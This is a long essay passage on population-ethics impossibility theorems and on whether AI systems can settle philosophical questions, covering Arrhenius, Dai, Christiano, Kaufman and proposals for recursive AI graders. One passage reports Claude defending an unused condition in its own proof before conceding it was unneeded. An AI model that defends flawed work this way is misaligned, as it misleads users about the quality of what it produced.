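Once Thomas had corrected the proof, it was settled that no theory can satisfy all five conditions, given the assumptions about welfare and transitivity. This is a negative thesis, like Gettier's, but a proof is harder to dispute than a judgment about a case. Philosophers went from Parfit's informal paradox to a precise theorem in less than thirty years, far faster than they have dealt with most of their questions. However, the proof doesn't show which condition to drop, and each side can deny a different premise.

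A rough calculation shows why people can accept the same theorem and still disagree. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in each of the five conditions and treats them as independent. When she learns that at least one is false, her confidence in each should fall to about 76 percent, so she will still think each is probably true. Someone who began with only 60 percent confidence in Weak Quality Addition, and 90 percent in the rest, should now be about 34 percent confident in it and 84 percent confident in each of the others. He will probably accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who instead doubted Non-Elitism will reach a different view by the same reasoning.

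Arrhenius draws a more drastic lesson. He says that since our considered beliefs are inconsistent and a justified theory must be consistent, we would seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. This does not follow, because a consistent theory may be justified even though it contradicts one of our intuitions. Scientists give up plausible beliefs when they conflict with better ones. The argument does show that no theory can be justified by fitting every intuition, so a theory's defender has to explain why the intuition she rejects deserves less trust.

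The standard way around Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking is to allow comparisons between different people's welfare. Arrhenius observes that his own theorem holds even if we can make these comparisons perfectly, on the best possible scale. So although AI assistants might resolve many moral disputes by supplying facts, no fact about people's welfare could resolve this one.

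The theorems also affect anyone who wants to build a ranking of outcomes into an AI system. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function", applies Arrhenius's work to this problem (AGI means an AI system with general abilities). A designer who gives a system a utility function has chosen which condition to violate, whether or not she realises it. Leaving some outcomes unranked does not by itself avoid the choice, because Arrhenius's 2011 theorem does not assume that every pair of populations is comparable. Someone could leave the value of large future populations open for now, as deferred reflection recommends, but would still have to violate one of the conditions in the end.

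### The 2021 joint statement

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) tried to change the field's direction in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* The 29 signatories, mostly philosophers and economists, included Ord, MacAskill, Yew-Kwang Ng, who had published an early impossibility result, and Torbjörn Tännsjö, who had argued for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius did not sign. The signatories agreed on three points.

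1. A theory can entail the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate.
2. The fact that many plausible principles lead to the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other features of a theory matter too, and may be decisive.

They did not say whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and they did not endorse total utilitarianism or any other theory. They took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour, on whether the idea of a life worth living is well defined, or on any population policy.

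Each signatory endorsed at least one of five arguments for the shared points, and some rejected one or more of the others. The first is that the intuition against the conclusion may be unreliable. People cannot picture trillions of lives, they may imagine themselves among the happy few, and they may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. The second is that the impossibility theorems are strong arguments for the conclusion, since every way of avoiding it has drawbacks.

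The signatories who made this second argument added that average utilitarianism does not avoid the problem once past people are included. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. Adding 1 billion people at 100 brings the average to just under 1, while adding 200 billion people at 2 brings it to about 1.3. An average utilitarian must therefore prefer the huge group with poor lives.

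The third argument, a practical one, is that real populations have limits, so theories that disagree about imaginary populations may recommend the same policies. The first response to the puzzles in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* is that, given the actual facts, all theories may favour the same climate policy. This is reassuring for governments today but less so for plans about the long-term future, because a civilisation with vastly more resources might have to choose between fewer excellent lives and a much larger number of modest ones.

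The other two arguments are that "a life barely worth living" may have no clear meaning outside a particular context, and that person-affecting views may give no reason to prefer the smaller population when the two populations contain different people. Someone who thinks the conclusion is true could therefore sign the same statement as someone who thinks it is meaningless.

Critics replied that the statement contained little new argument and relied on the prestige of its signatories, and that thirty equally prominent people might have signed an opposing one. Defenders said that joint statements are common in science and that it is useful to know what leading researchers think. The statement shows that experts with very different theories can agree on something, but because the signatories chose to join, it does not show what share of the field agrees with them.

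The agreement also makes it harder to settle which theory is right, because theories that researchers might once have ruled out for entailing the Repugnant Conclusion are candidates again. This is progress of a kind if the true theory was among those excluded. Parfit came to accept part of this view. In 2017 he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake" and wrote that "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

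### AI-written proofs in ethics

Finding proofs like Arrhenius's seems a promising task for AI. The mathematics is simpler than in many undergraduate exercises. The hard part is finding a set of conditions whose conflict teaches people something, and an AI system could try far more combinations than a person could. In an informal test, one supporter of this idea asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, with different guidance each time. The supporter judged whether the results were interesting but did not carefully verify them.

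| Claude's claim | The experimenter's judgment |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain which moral theory is true does not let anyone escape Arrhenius's result | Somewhat interesting, but obvious on reflection |
| A theory that cares about both total welfare and the worst individual complaints either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale | Uninteresting, because the definition of reducing complaints does all the work |
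| No AI agent can satisfy five reasonable conditions for good behaviour | Uninteresting, because it is a special case of a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1970 |

Claude noticed the weaknesses in the second and third proofs without prompting. A commenter who works with formal arguments was harsher about the results and found errors the experimenter had not mentioned. The first proof introduced a condition it never used. Claude came close to admitting this, then defended the condition, and finally conceded that the result held without it. Another condition applied only to populations that "differ by at most some fixed bounded amount", which is true of any two populations. Claude had also put loose examples inside what should have been an exact definition.

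The commenter had found AI systems surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general, even at the parts that resemble mathematics, and suggested two reasons. Developers can train a system on mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is much harder to do in philosophy. Systems also learn from text that contains a lot of bad philosophical reasoning but relatively little bad mathematics.

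Three short sessions with an unnamed model are weak evidence about what AI can do in late 2026, when AI systems have proved much harder theorems. No larger or more recent trial of AI-written impossibility proofs in ethics appears to have been published. The suggested next step was to have many copies of a system write dozens of proofs and another copy discard the trivial ones. That would be easy to try, but somebody would still have to judge which of the remaining proofs matter. Given the commenter's list of errors, that judge probably should not be the person who wrote the prompts.

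Specialists still debate the first of Claude's topics. Introducing uncertainty about which population will exist does not avoid the theorems. According to *Population Ethics under Risk*, the traditional conditions do not cover gambles of this kind. But a complete theory of gambles must also rank outcomes that are certain, and Arrhenius's conditions still conflict there.

Checking a proof is easier than choosing the conditions it starts from. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof, written in Lean, of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. Nobody seems to have done the same for Arrhenius's theorems. A Lean version would probably have exposed the mistake Thomas found, because Lean would have rejected a step that used numbers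 chosen for one population to draw a conclusion about another.

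## Two arguments from philosophy's record to AI, 2013 and 2026

Anyone who builds a ranking of outcomes into an AI system has to give up one of Arrhenius's conditions, and philosophers have no agreed way of choosing which. Wei Dai described a more general form of this difficulty in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), arguing from philosophy's record that nobody should be confident in an AI design that depends on solved philosophical problems. In August 2026 Kaufman drew a stronger conclusion from the same record, that philosophy will never produce a body of settled truths.

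### Dai's argument about confidence

Dai was addressing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose supporters were debating whether a small team should one day build a "Friendly AI" (FAI), a very capable system whose goals are safe for humanity. Dai quotes Carl Shulman, who expected an ideal team to adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai thought no team could meet those standards.

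1. Any design for such a system makes many philosophical assumptions, and some of them are hidden.
2. The system may fix many of these assumptions permanently, which makes them the last word on their subjects whether or not the team wants that.
3. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but they have fully solved virtually no significant problem.
4. A team is therefore very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to a wide range of philosophical problems.
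5. So it cannot reach a very high standard of proof that its design is safe.

The number of problems matters as much as their difficulty. Suppose a design depends on ten independent assumptions about matters such as what counts as a person and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and the team has a 90 percent chance of being right about each. The team's chance of being right about all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

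Step 3 is about agreement among philosophers, whereas step 4 is about whether a team has the right answers. A team could be right while philosophers went on disagreeing. But Shulman's standard requires the team to show that it is right, and it has little evidence of that if its arguments fail to persuade other competent people. The assumption that a safe design needs complete solutions is more doubtful.

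Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had written that the outside view works better than reasoning from the details when problems have similar causes, people tend to be too optimistic about them, and unforeseen troubles are common. Dai asked whether anyone wanted to argue that philosophical problems don't fit this description.

### Yudkowsky's reply that philosophers are the wrong comparison

Yudkowsky answered that he did not see philosophers as part of his reference class. Their ways of thinking and approaching problems seemed completely unlike anything he would consider trying, and he called those who cannot agree about free will "entirely different sorts of creatures". He also thought philosophical problems were simpler than they looked. In his view, the answer should fit on a page once somebody dispels the confusion, so these problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's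 shape is.

Yudkowsky believed that the computer scientist Gary Drescher had solved the problem of free will in the same way he had. He said he would have been nervous about looking for a test that certifies that a computation is not a person if Drescher had also spent decades looking for one with similar methods and failed.

Dai replied that the length of an answer has little to do with how hard it is to find. Computer scientists have long asked whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The answer is yes or no, but the question is famously hard. People at least know what a proof would look like. Dai thought that in philosophy they can only gain confidence in an idea slowly, by trying to find holes in it and failing.

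Dai also proposed better members for Yudkowsky's reference class: the people who devised utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory (a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty) and Solomonoff induction (a formal method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses). They all had exact and impressive ideas but missed problems that others found later. Dai had already written several posts criticising Yudkowsky's claimed solutions in ethics. He said he was less worried that the team would fail to solve its problems than that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly".

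Yudkowsky is right that a shared topic does not make a good reference class. Nobody forecasts the success of chemists from the record of alchemists, although both tried to transform substances. But chemists set themselves apart by getting results that other people could check, while Yudkowsky's main evidence was his own judgment that his solutions were correct. People who believe that a new approach has dissolved the old problems also form a reference class, and their record is poor. Ludwig Wittgenstein, for example, wrote in the preface to his first book that he had, in all essentials, found the final solution to the problems of philosophy, and he later abandoned much of the book.

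The same issue arises for AI systems, which differ from philosophers much more than Yudkowsky does. This difference is a good reason to doubt a forecast drawn from human philosophers, but it doesn't justify a more favourable one, because there is no long record of AI systems answering philosophical questions correctly.

### Christiano's proposal to postpone the questions

Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI safety, thought nobody had to solve the hard philosophical problems before building human-level AI. A team could aim for a machine that pursues the outcomes people would have pursued if they had thought for longer, or one that leaves its owners in control and free to make further choices. Whether people would agree, after thinking for longer, that the machine had basically followed their wishes is then a mostly empirical question, though it is hard to test. He added that there are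 usually many ways to reach a goal, and they are unlikely to all require the same impossible step.

This is an early version of deferred reflection. If it works, the second step of Dai's argument no longer holds, because the system no longer fixes the answers.

Dai replied that each design brings hard philosophical problems. Christiano's team would have to decide what "thought longer" and "remain in control" mean. An advanced AI system would inevitably influence people's options and choices, so people could keep formal authority and still choose whatever the system steered them toward. Dai was also uneasy about empirical questions that are hard to test, such as finding the security holes in a program.

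Christiano answered that people can achieve something without defining it exactly, as when parents raise independent children without defining independence. He had also said that people must face the question of what "thought longer" means whether or not machines are involved. Dai did not understand this point, and replied that if nobody were trying to build such AI, people would have much more time for these problems and a much better chance of getting them right. Christiano explained that people implicitly accept some process of reflection whenever they reflect.

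The two also disagreed about competition. Dai expected people with short planning horizons, or with values they thought were simple, to use each new AI capability at once, while careful people waited for safety research. Since AI systems are easy to copy, the careful people could lose most of their influence over the future after even a short delay. Dai thought only a "singleton", a single authority able to block dangerous technology everywhere, could prevent this. Christiano accepted that a singleton would help, as it would with any dangerous technology, but he did not think it was the only remedy. He thought Dai was too confident in a pessimistic view that rested on intuition and a few unrepresentative examples.

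Whether Dai or Christiano is right depends on whether people could correct a flawed definition of "thought longer" after the system was running. If they could, they could revise anything the team had assumed, and philosophy's record would count for little against the plan. If the first version fixed who could change it and how, Dai's argument would apply to the process of reflection instead of its results. Christiano could still be right even if philosophers never agree on an exact definition, as long as all the reasonable definitions leave people able to change their minds.

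### Dai's later views

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described how his interests had moved from science through probability and decision theory to *metaphilosophy*, the study of what people are doing when they do philosophy. He thought it might be important for AI systems to be competent at philosophy, and that understanding how people do it would help in building such systems. He reported that he was making little progress and that almost nobody else was interested. Of four unnamed people he knew who worked on AI safety, one planned to leave philosophical questions to human minds copied into software. Another was fairly confident in a method for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up.

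One commenter, who was building a company at the time, doubted that the problem was real. The commenter argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so they would learn more about philosophy by building institutions and technology. The commenter also thought there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified by building institutions or technology. He accepted that there may be no correct method and wished more people would study that possibility.

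Another reader pointed out that if there is no correct method, people have more reason to work on the question of method now. They could leave a question with a right answer to AI systems that are better at finding it. But if the choice of method depends on what people endorse, they have to make it before they hand the work over, even if they plan to defer every other question of value.

Dai also estimates, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging from the record of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true). He thinks people may need a solution to defend themselves against AI systems skilled at persuasion. He also worries about starting a movement to solve such problems without warning its members how long it may take, since their income and status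 would come to depend on believing in their own solutions. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai argues for pausing AI development now, partly to allow time for this work.

His comparison supports a minimum time better than it supports an estimate of decades. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica*, which began modern metaethics, appeared in 1903, and the field is still divided. A record with no finished cases can show that a task takes longer than 120 years, but not that another thirty or fifty would be enough. The better argument for optimism is that few people have worked on metaphilosophy, so it may have easier gains left than older fields.

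### Whether a good future needs agreement

In 2026 Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought's podcast. They discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems on crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that people can check code and proofs, but, as Bentham's Bulldog observes in *Can AI do philosophy?*, answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. Moorhouse and Dai also discussed whether a good future requires philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

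If institutions are enough, philosophy's record matters much less to plans for AI. Democracies already let people with incompatible religions and moral theories live together. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill repeated his warning against fixing today's best guesses forever. Good institutions could keep people's options open without requiring them to agree on a theory. People could also bargain, so that those who want as much happiness as possible and those who want untouched wilderness each control part of the resources.

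Bargaining works best when each side cares mainly about its own share. Someone who believes that software minds can suffer will not accept a settlement that lets the neighbours treat theirs as they please. Institutions also depend on philosophical assumptions. A rule of one vote per person requires deciding who is a person, and if AI systems qualify, a group could win an election by making copies of its members. Dai's written remarks add the practical difficulty that advanced AI may concentrate power in ways that no good solution can prevent. Anyone who gained enough power could ignore a constitution meant to protect reflection.

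Institutions can therefore replace agreement on most moral questions, but people would still need to agree roughly on whose interests count and on what separates persuasion from manipulation. These are far fewer questions than philosophers have failed to settle. Agreement on verdicts might be enough, as it was for slavery, though both questions raise issues about minds and reasons on which philosophers disagree.

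### Kaufman's argument and the replies to it

Kaufman attacked philosophers who use AI in their research and say that only the result matters, since nobody would care how a cure for cancer was discovered. He thought they misunderstood their own subject. He said there has been "sustained and credible disagreement for millennia" on every significant topic, and that the history of these disputes makes it obvious they will never lead to a "pile of truths". Theories also return after philosophers have supposedly refuted them. In his view, philosophy is much more like literature than science because a philosopher's work expresses a particular history, outlook and voice, so it matters where an idea comes from. He doubted that software without feelings could help anyone understand beauty or obligation.

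Dai and Kaufman start from almost the same evidence, but Dai needs to show only that answers come slowly and are hard to verify, while Kaufman has to show that they will never come. If philosophers settled one big question every few centuries, Dai's warning would still hold, but Kaufman's forecast would be false.

Kaufman's main example of a returning theory is functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays and so allows that a machine could have one. He called it a dead letter that enthusiasm for AI had revived. Commenters replied that philosophers had worked on it throughout the intervening decades and that it was the most popular theory of its kind in the PhilPapers survey. Kaufman then said only that it had been on its way out. More generally, the philosopher Galen Strawson said in the same discussion that some of the great dead philosophers got things right that we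 now get wrong. A theory may return because its refutation was bad, in which case its return is evidence that the inquiry was unreliable, not that the question is unanswerable.

The philosopher David Wallace raised the selection effect and questioned Kaufman's certainty. Kaufman told philosophers to be humble because nothing in their subject gets settled, yet his own case relied on contested claims, such as that AI could not even potentially be conscious and that philosophy resembles literature. Kaufman replied that if philosophy is unending controversy, it is no objection to his view that it is controversial. His position is then consistent, but he has no grounds for calling the conclusion "blindingly obvious".

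Other commenters argued that AI could help even if the big disputes never end. One suggested that it might establish many smaller truths, such as that a particular big view has an unexpected consequence or that two modest views are incompatible. Arrhenius's theorems are already truths of this kind. A completed philosophy would then resemble a set of mathematical systems, each showing what follows from different starting points. The commenter told Kaufman that if there are no such truths to find, it is hard to see why philosophy is worth doing, and if there are, it is hard to see why very capable AI would not help find them. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero similarly described much of analytic philosophy as taking a claim and trying objections until one works, which is laborious work that suits a machine.

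This is a good reply on behalf of AI in philosophy, but it gives little reason to hope that deferred reflection will reach a conclusion. A complete map of consistent positions would let people see what they would have to give up to hold each one, and then they would have to choose. People who chose differently would still disagree, though with fewer mistakes.

A commenter who had reservations about AI research questioned whether so much of the disagreement is credible. The commenter said that much published philosophy is mediocre and that the profession rewards clever contrarians. AI systems that steered readers toward the best work might therefore make convergence more likely, and might be less subject to social and economic pressure. If the commenter is right, counting rival views overstates how divided careful inquirers are. The claim is testable, but the survey evidence is not encouraging,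 since specialists did not consistently agree with one another more than other philosophers did.

Kaufman's argument is stronger as a claim about why people should do philosophy themselves. Another commenter, Mitchell-Yellin, distinguished a philosophical work's value to its author from its value to its readers. A reader may not care how a good argument came about, but an author who let a machine write it would lose the understanding that comes from working it out. People who reflect on their values are in the author's position, because they have to live by the conclusions. This supports plans in which AI systems present arguments and people judge them.

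### Parfit on the youth of secular ethics

Kaufman spoke of millennia, but people may have spent much less time than that on moral questions. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that ethics without religion has barely begun. He wrote that in most civilisations most people have believed in a god or gods, and that before the recent past very few atheists made ethics their life's work. These few may have included Buddha, Confucius, some ancient Greeks and Romans, and much later Hume and Sidgwick. After Sidgwick, many of the atheists who became professional moral philosophers studied the meaning of moral language instead of which acts are right.

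Parfit concluded that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. Because nobody could yet predict whether they would all reach agreement, as mathematicians do, he thought it was "not irrational to have high hopes".

Parfit may have drawn the boundary of secular ethics too tightly. Kant believed in God, but his test for principles does not mention God, and a secular philosopher can use it unchanged. Still, religious belief did restrict which conclusions most people could publicly defend, and restricted inquiry is weak evidence about what free inquiry would find. Another four decades have passed since Parfit wrote, and in the years covered by surveys, philosophers did not move toward agreement on general moral theories. Parfit's argument also applies only to ethics, so it does not explain the disputes about knowledge and free will on Kaufman's list.

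Even outside ethics, calendar time is a poor measure of effort because the number of philosophers has changed so much. Suppose that an average of 200 people worked seriously on philosophy at any time in the 2,400 years before 1960, and that the profession then grew steadily from 1,000 people to the 7,685 whom the PhilPapers survey targeted in 2020. The first period would account for 480,000 philosopher-years and the second for about 260,000, so more than a third of the effort would have come in the last sixty years. If the earlier average was only 50 people, the share would be more than two thirds. The averages and the 1960 figure are guesses, but a large share of the effort would be recent under a wide range of assumptions.

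This weakens the claim that able people have tried for millennia and failed. It also makes the lack of convergence since 1960 more significant, because so much of the work dates from that period. If the first set of guesses is right, a million AI copies, each working at the pace of one philosopher, would match all past effort in about nine months. But copies of one system are likely to make the same mistakes, so they would add much less than a million independent thinkers.

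### Choosing the reference class

Any case belongs to many classes, and different classes give different forecasts. Dai knew he faced this *reference-class problem*. Dai's post quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and adjusting the result with an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case. Dai found this advice hard to apply and asked readers which classes to use besides past attempts to solve philosophical problems.

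The forecast depends heavily on how much weight Hilbert's and Russell's lists each get. By the earlier count, ten of Hilbert's 23 problems closed in about a century, and none of Russell's twelve or so did. A standard way to avoid drawing certainty from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each list. The estimated chance that a question closes in a century is then 11 in 25, or 44 percent, for Hilbert's class, and 1 in 14, or 7 percent, for Russell's. Giving Hilbert's class a tenth of the weight produces a forecast of about 11 percent, and weighting the two equally produces 26 percent.

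Under Yudkowsky's rule, the problems in a class should have similar causes, which suggests grouping questions by what makes them easy or hard to settle. The most plausible factors are checkable answers and premises that opponents cannot easily deny. By this standard, the choice between consequentialism and deontology belongs with Russell's problems. Some moral disputes depend on how much an animal can suffer, which is partly a scientific question and deserves a more hopeful forecast. It is therefore a mistake to apply one forecast for "philosophy" to everything that people might reflect on.

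### A model of what the record implies

Weighting classes still leaves open what a long dispute implies about a single question. A simple model, which measures the record in effort instead of centuries, helps to answer this, though all the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that a share q of philosophical questions can never close and that every other question closes at a constant rate per unit of effort. Let c be past effort divided by the effort that a closable question needs on average, so that c is the number of closures to expect per closable question. After that effort, the chance that a question which is still open can never close is

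q / (q + (1 − q)e⁻ᶜ).

If 20 of 100 questions can never close, and past effort was enough for two expected closures per closable question (c = 2), about 11 of the other 80 will still be open. The 20 that can never close then make up 65 percent of the 31 open questions. If past effort was enough for only 0.2 expected closures per closable question, about 65 of the 80 will still be open, and the 20 make up only 23 percent of the 85 open questions. Further effort equal to ten times the past total would have about a 35 percent chance of closing a given open question in the first case and a 66 percent chance in the second.

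| Share of questions assumed unclosable | Expected closures from past effort | Chance that an open question is unclosable | Chance that ten times the past effort closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 28% | 72% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 6% | 81% |
| 20% | 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 23% | 66% |
| 50% | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 55% | 39% |

In this model, the less people have tried, the more hopeful the remaining questions look, which is Parfit's point in numerical form. But if past effort was enough for only 0.02 expected closures, and 20 percent of questions are unclosable, ten times as much effort would close an open question only 14 percent of the time, because even the closable questions would be too hard.

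The model also shows a problem in Kaufman's reasoning. If we start by assuming that 20 percent of questions can never close, past effort would have to be more than four times what a closable question needs on average before anyone could be 95 percent sure that an open question is one of them. But that much effort should already have closed about 79 of the 100 questions, and Kaufman says that no significant subject has escaped lasting disagreement. If he is right, either nearly all philosophical questions are unclosable or people have barely begun working on them, and the record alone cannot show which. He needs a separate reason to prefer the first explanation, and it would have to come from his comparison of philosophy with literature.

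By the same method, the effect of Dai's proposed pause looks modest. Thirty more years of work by 7,685 philosophers would add 230,000 philosopher-years, a little under a third of the rough total of 740,000. Assuming 20 percent of questions can never be closed, the extra work would have about a 5 percent chance of closing a given open question if c is 0.2, and about a 16 percent chance if c is 2. As Dai suggests, the time would be better used on one neglected problem than spread over the whole subject.

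The constant rate is the model's least realistic assumption, since the questions about slavery and atoms both stayed open for some two thousand years and then closed fairly quickly. AI could change the rate as well as the amount of effort, by finding new methods or new facts. It could also make it possible to close some questions that are beyond human ability. These possibilities all favour reflection, but the size of their effect has to be estimated from the inside view, because no past case involved inquirers more capable than humans.

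The model also counts every closure as a success, which Dai would not accept. If one closure in five reaches a wrong answer, the 66 percent chance of closing a question divides into a 53 percent chance of getting it right and a 13 percent chance of getting it wrong. People can return to an open question later, but they cannot correct a wrong answer they have built into a system that nobody can change.

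## AI systems doing philosophy in 2025 and 2026

No past inquirers were more capable than humans, so a forecast of what more capable ones would achieve has to start from why humans have done badly at philosophy. One possible reason is that philosophical questions have ordinary answers that the human mind is too weak to find.

### Whether humans fall short

Colin McGinn argued in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) that a question can have a natural answer that a particular kind of mind cannot grasp, as a monkey cannot grasp what an electron is. He thinks the link between the brain and consciousness is beyond humans in this way. If he is right, we should expect centuries of failure on such questions, and that failure is no reason to think they lack answers.

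Van Inwagen's argument that it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were just barely sufficient for philosophy also applies to AI. If human ability is unlikely to fall exactly at the required level, it is also unlikely to fall just short of it, so a system slightly better than the best human philosophers would probably fail too. Developers who keep improving their systems could still reach that level without a coincidence, but van Inwagen's argument does not show how much improvement that would take.

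In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers suggests that humans may have crossed a threshold of intelligence above which we can eventually answer a very wide range of questions. If that range includes philosophical questions, AI would mainly bring the answers sooner. If it doesn't, he thinks we might still answer them by enhancing our own intelligence or by building more intelligent beings.

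Whether any level of intelligence would be enough to settle philosophical questions depends on a thesis Chalmers defended in an earlier book, *Constructing the World*. He argued that an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental empirical truths could know every truth, including the philosophical ones. The thesis is least secure in ethics, where deferred reflection most depends on it. Basic moral principles may not follow from any empirical facts, and Chalmers allows that even an ideal reasoner might be unable to grasp such truths. In that case, more intelligence would not guarantee convergence on ethics.

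AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and philosophers disagree about how much this shows about philosophy. Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science in its own right, as mathematics is, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, the abilities behind AI's recent results in mathematics should be useful in ethics. Wei Dai thinks philosophy is exceptional. We understand scientific reasoning well enough to have written down an idealised version of it, Solomonoff induction, but nobody has produced anything comparable for philosophy.

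### What AI would change in each explanation

Chalmers's seven explanations for weak convergence give a more detailed way to ask what AI would add. The table gives a judgment on each.

| Explanation | Likely effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions leave philosophy for new sciences | Speeds this up but leaves the rest | AI could help found new sciences, but the remaining questions would be as hard as before |
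| There is no objective truth to find | Leaves it | Better reasoning cannot find a fact that does not exist |
| People use words differently | Mostly removes it | A system can track each side's usage and restate the dispute without the disputed word |
| Philosophical claims are remote from data | Removes it in places | New measurements might show how much an animal suffers, but not how much its suffering matters |
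| Careers, loyalties and rewards | Could remove or worsen it | AI systems have no careers to protect, but a few companies decide how to train them |
| Flaws in human reasoning | Removes some and adds others | AI systems don't tire, but they learn from text that contains human errors |
| Evolution did not select for philosophical ability | Replaces it with another problem | Developers can train for this ability only if they can recognise it |

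The clearest gain from AI assistance is in resolving verbal disputes. Suppose one person says that we are free because we act on our own desires, and another says that we are not free, because earlier events determine those desires. An assistant could ask both to restate their claims without the word "free", and they might find that they disagree only about what the word means. This would help less in ethics, where Chalmers doubts that the basic disputes are verbal.

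AI could make the sociological problem much worse. Quine's influence kept one distinction out of favour among philosophers for decades, even though he worked through a limited number of colleagues and students. A company whose assistant answers most students' questions about ethics would reach far more people, and its training choices might influence them unintentionally.

Capable assistants might also make premise deniability worse by helping everyone find a premise to reject and refine their view to fit. A rule consequentialist who once needed years to answer the charge of rule worship might have ten good answers within hours, and each of her critics might have as many replies just as quickly.

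### The 60 percent estimate

The most explicit recent case for AI philosophy is *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought by Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein. He puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate has no date and doesn't cover whether anyone will build such systems or whether people would believe them. If each of those steps had a 50 percent chance, given the one before, the chance that people end up following the right answers would be 15 percent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). He is more confident that AI systems will come closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't reach them.

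He gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so AI systems could work on it quickly. A world with advanced AI would have a huge amount of intellectual labour for designing better methods. And people already know many things that nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the range of any telescope. Evolution gave us this ability without selecting for philosophical skill, so he expects developers who deliberately aim for that skill to do better.

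The argument from human knowledge is the weakest of these, because many of his philosophical examples are negative theses. He says philosophers now know that average utilitarianism is false, and so is logical positivism, which treated claims as meaningless unless they were verifiable or true by definition. Philosophers are fairly good at ruling theories out, but deferred reflection also needs some positive answers. He also claims to know the solution to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, but he accepts that others disagree about which philosophical claims people know.

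He considers the objection that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that began with wrong assumptions would still end up with wrong beliefs. Another objection is that a system that cannot feel pain may be unable to see why pain is bad. He replies that current models, having learned from human writing, already agree that pointless agony is bad, and that people could build conscious AI systems if consciousness turned out to be necessary. But a system that copies our judgments has no obvious way to correct them, and if people studied ethics by building minds that can suffer, they would face one of the moral questions they had hoped to postpone.

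He judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. If AI systems only came to resemble very sharp philosophers, he would expect them to make sensible decisions but not to converge, since sharp philosophers do not converge either. He therefore looks for methods that could take AI systems further.

### A ladder of graders

One of his proposals is an "escalating ladder".

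1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, ignoring whether they reach conclusions the graders like.
2. Developers modify the systems to earn higher grades, until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, because it is easier to see that Parfit's work is excellent than to write at his level.

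The main objection is that skill may not favour any particular conclusion. The ideal Kantian might be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder would produce better and better defenders of both theories. Bentham's Bulldog answers that enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may let them see that a moral theory is true. But biologists also had evidence, such as fossils, island species and the bones of a bat's wing. Without that evidence, a clearer thinker could have remained in Hume's position, able to criticise the design argument but not to offer a good alternative.

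It is also doubtful that recognising good philosophy is always easier than producing it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but checking that a chess move is the best is about as hard as finding the best move, because the checker has to consider every reply. A philosophical argument succeeds only if it can be defended against objections, and the defence against further objections, so judging one may be more like checking a chess move. Small errors in judging would then accumulate. If each generation had a 97 percent chance of choosing a successor that is wiser and not just more impressive, the chance of twenty correct choices in a row would be 54 percent.

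On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse told Adelstein that he doubted recursive grading would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed how anyone could tell that a system was superhuman at philosophy, and whether graders would reject answers that seem weird to humans and so settle on something mediocre. Graders in ancient Athens, for example, might have marked down an argument that slavery was wrong.

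### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog calls a proposal he credits to Carl Shulman "arguably the most promising". Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning general rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, another prefer simple theories, and a third trust abstract principles first. Developers would compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the most accurate systems questions whose answers can't be checked, and trust the replies.

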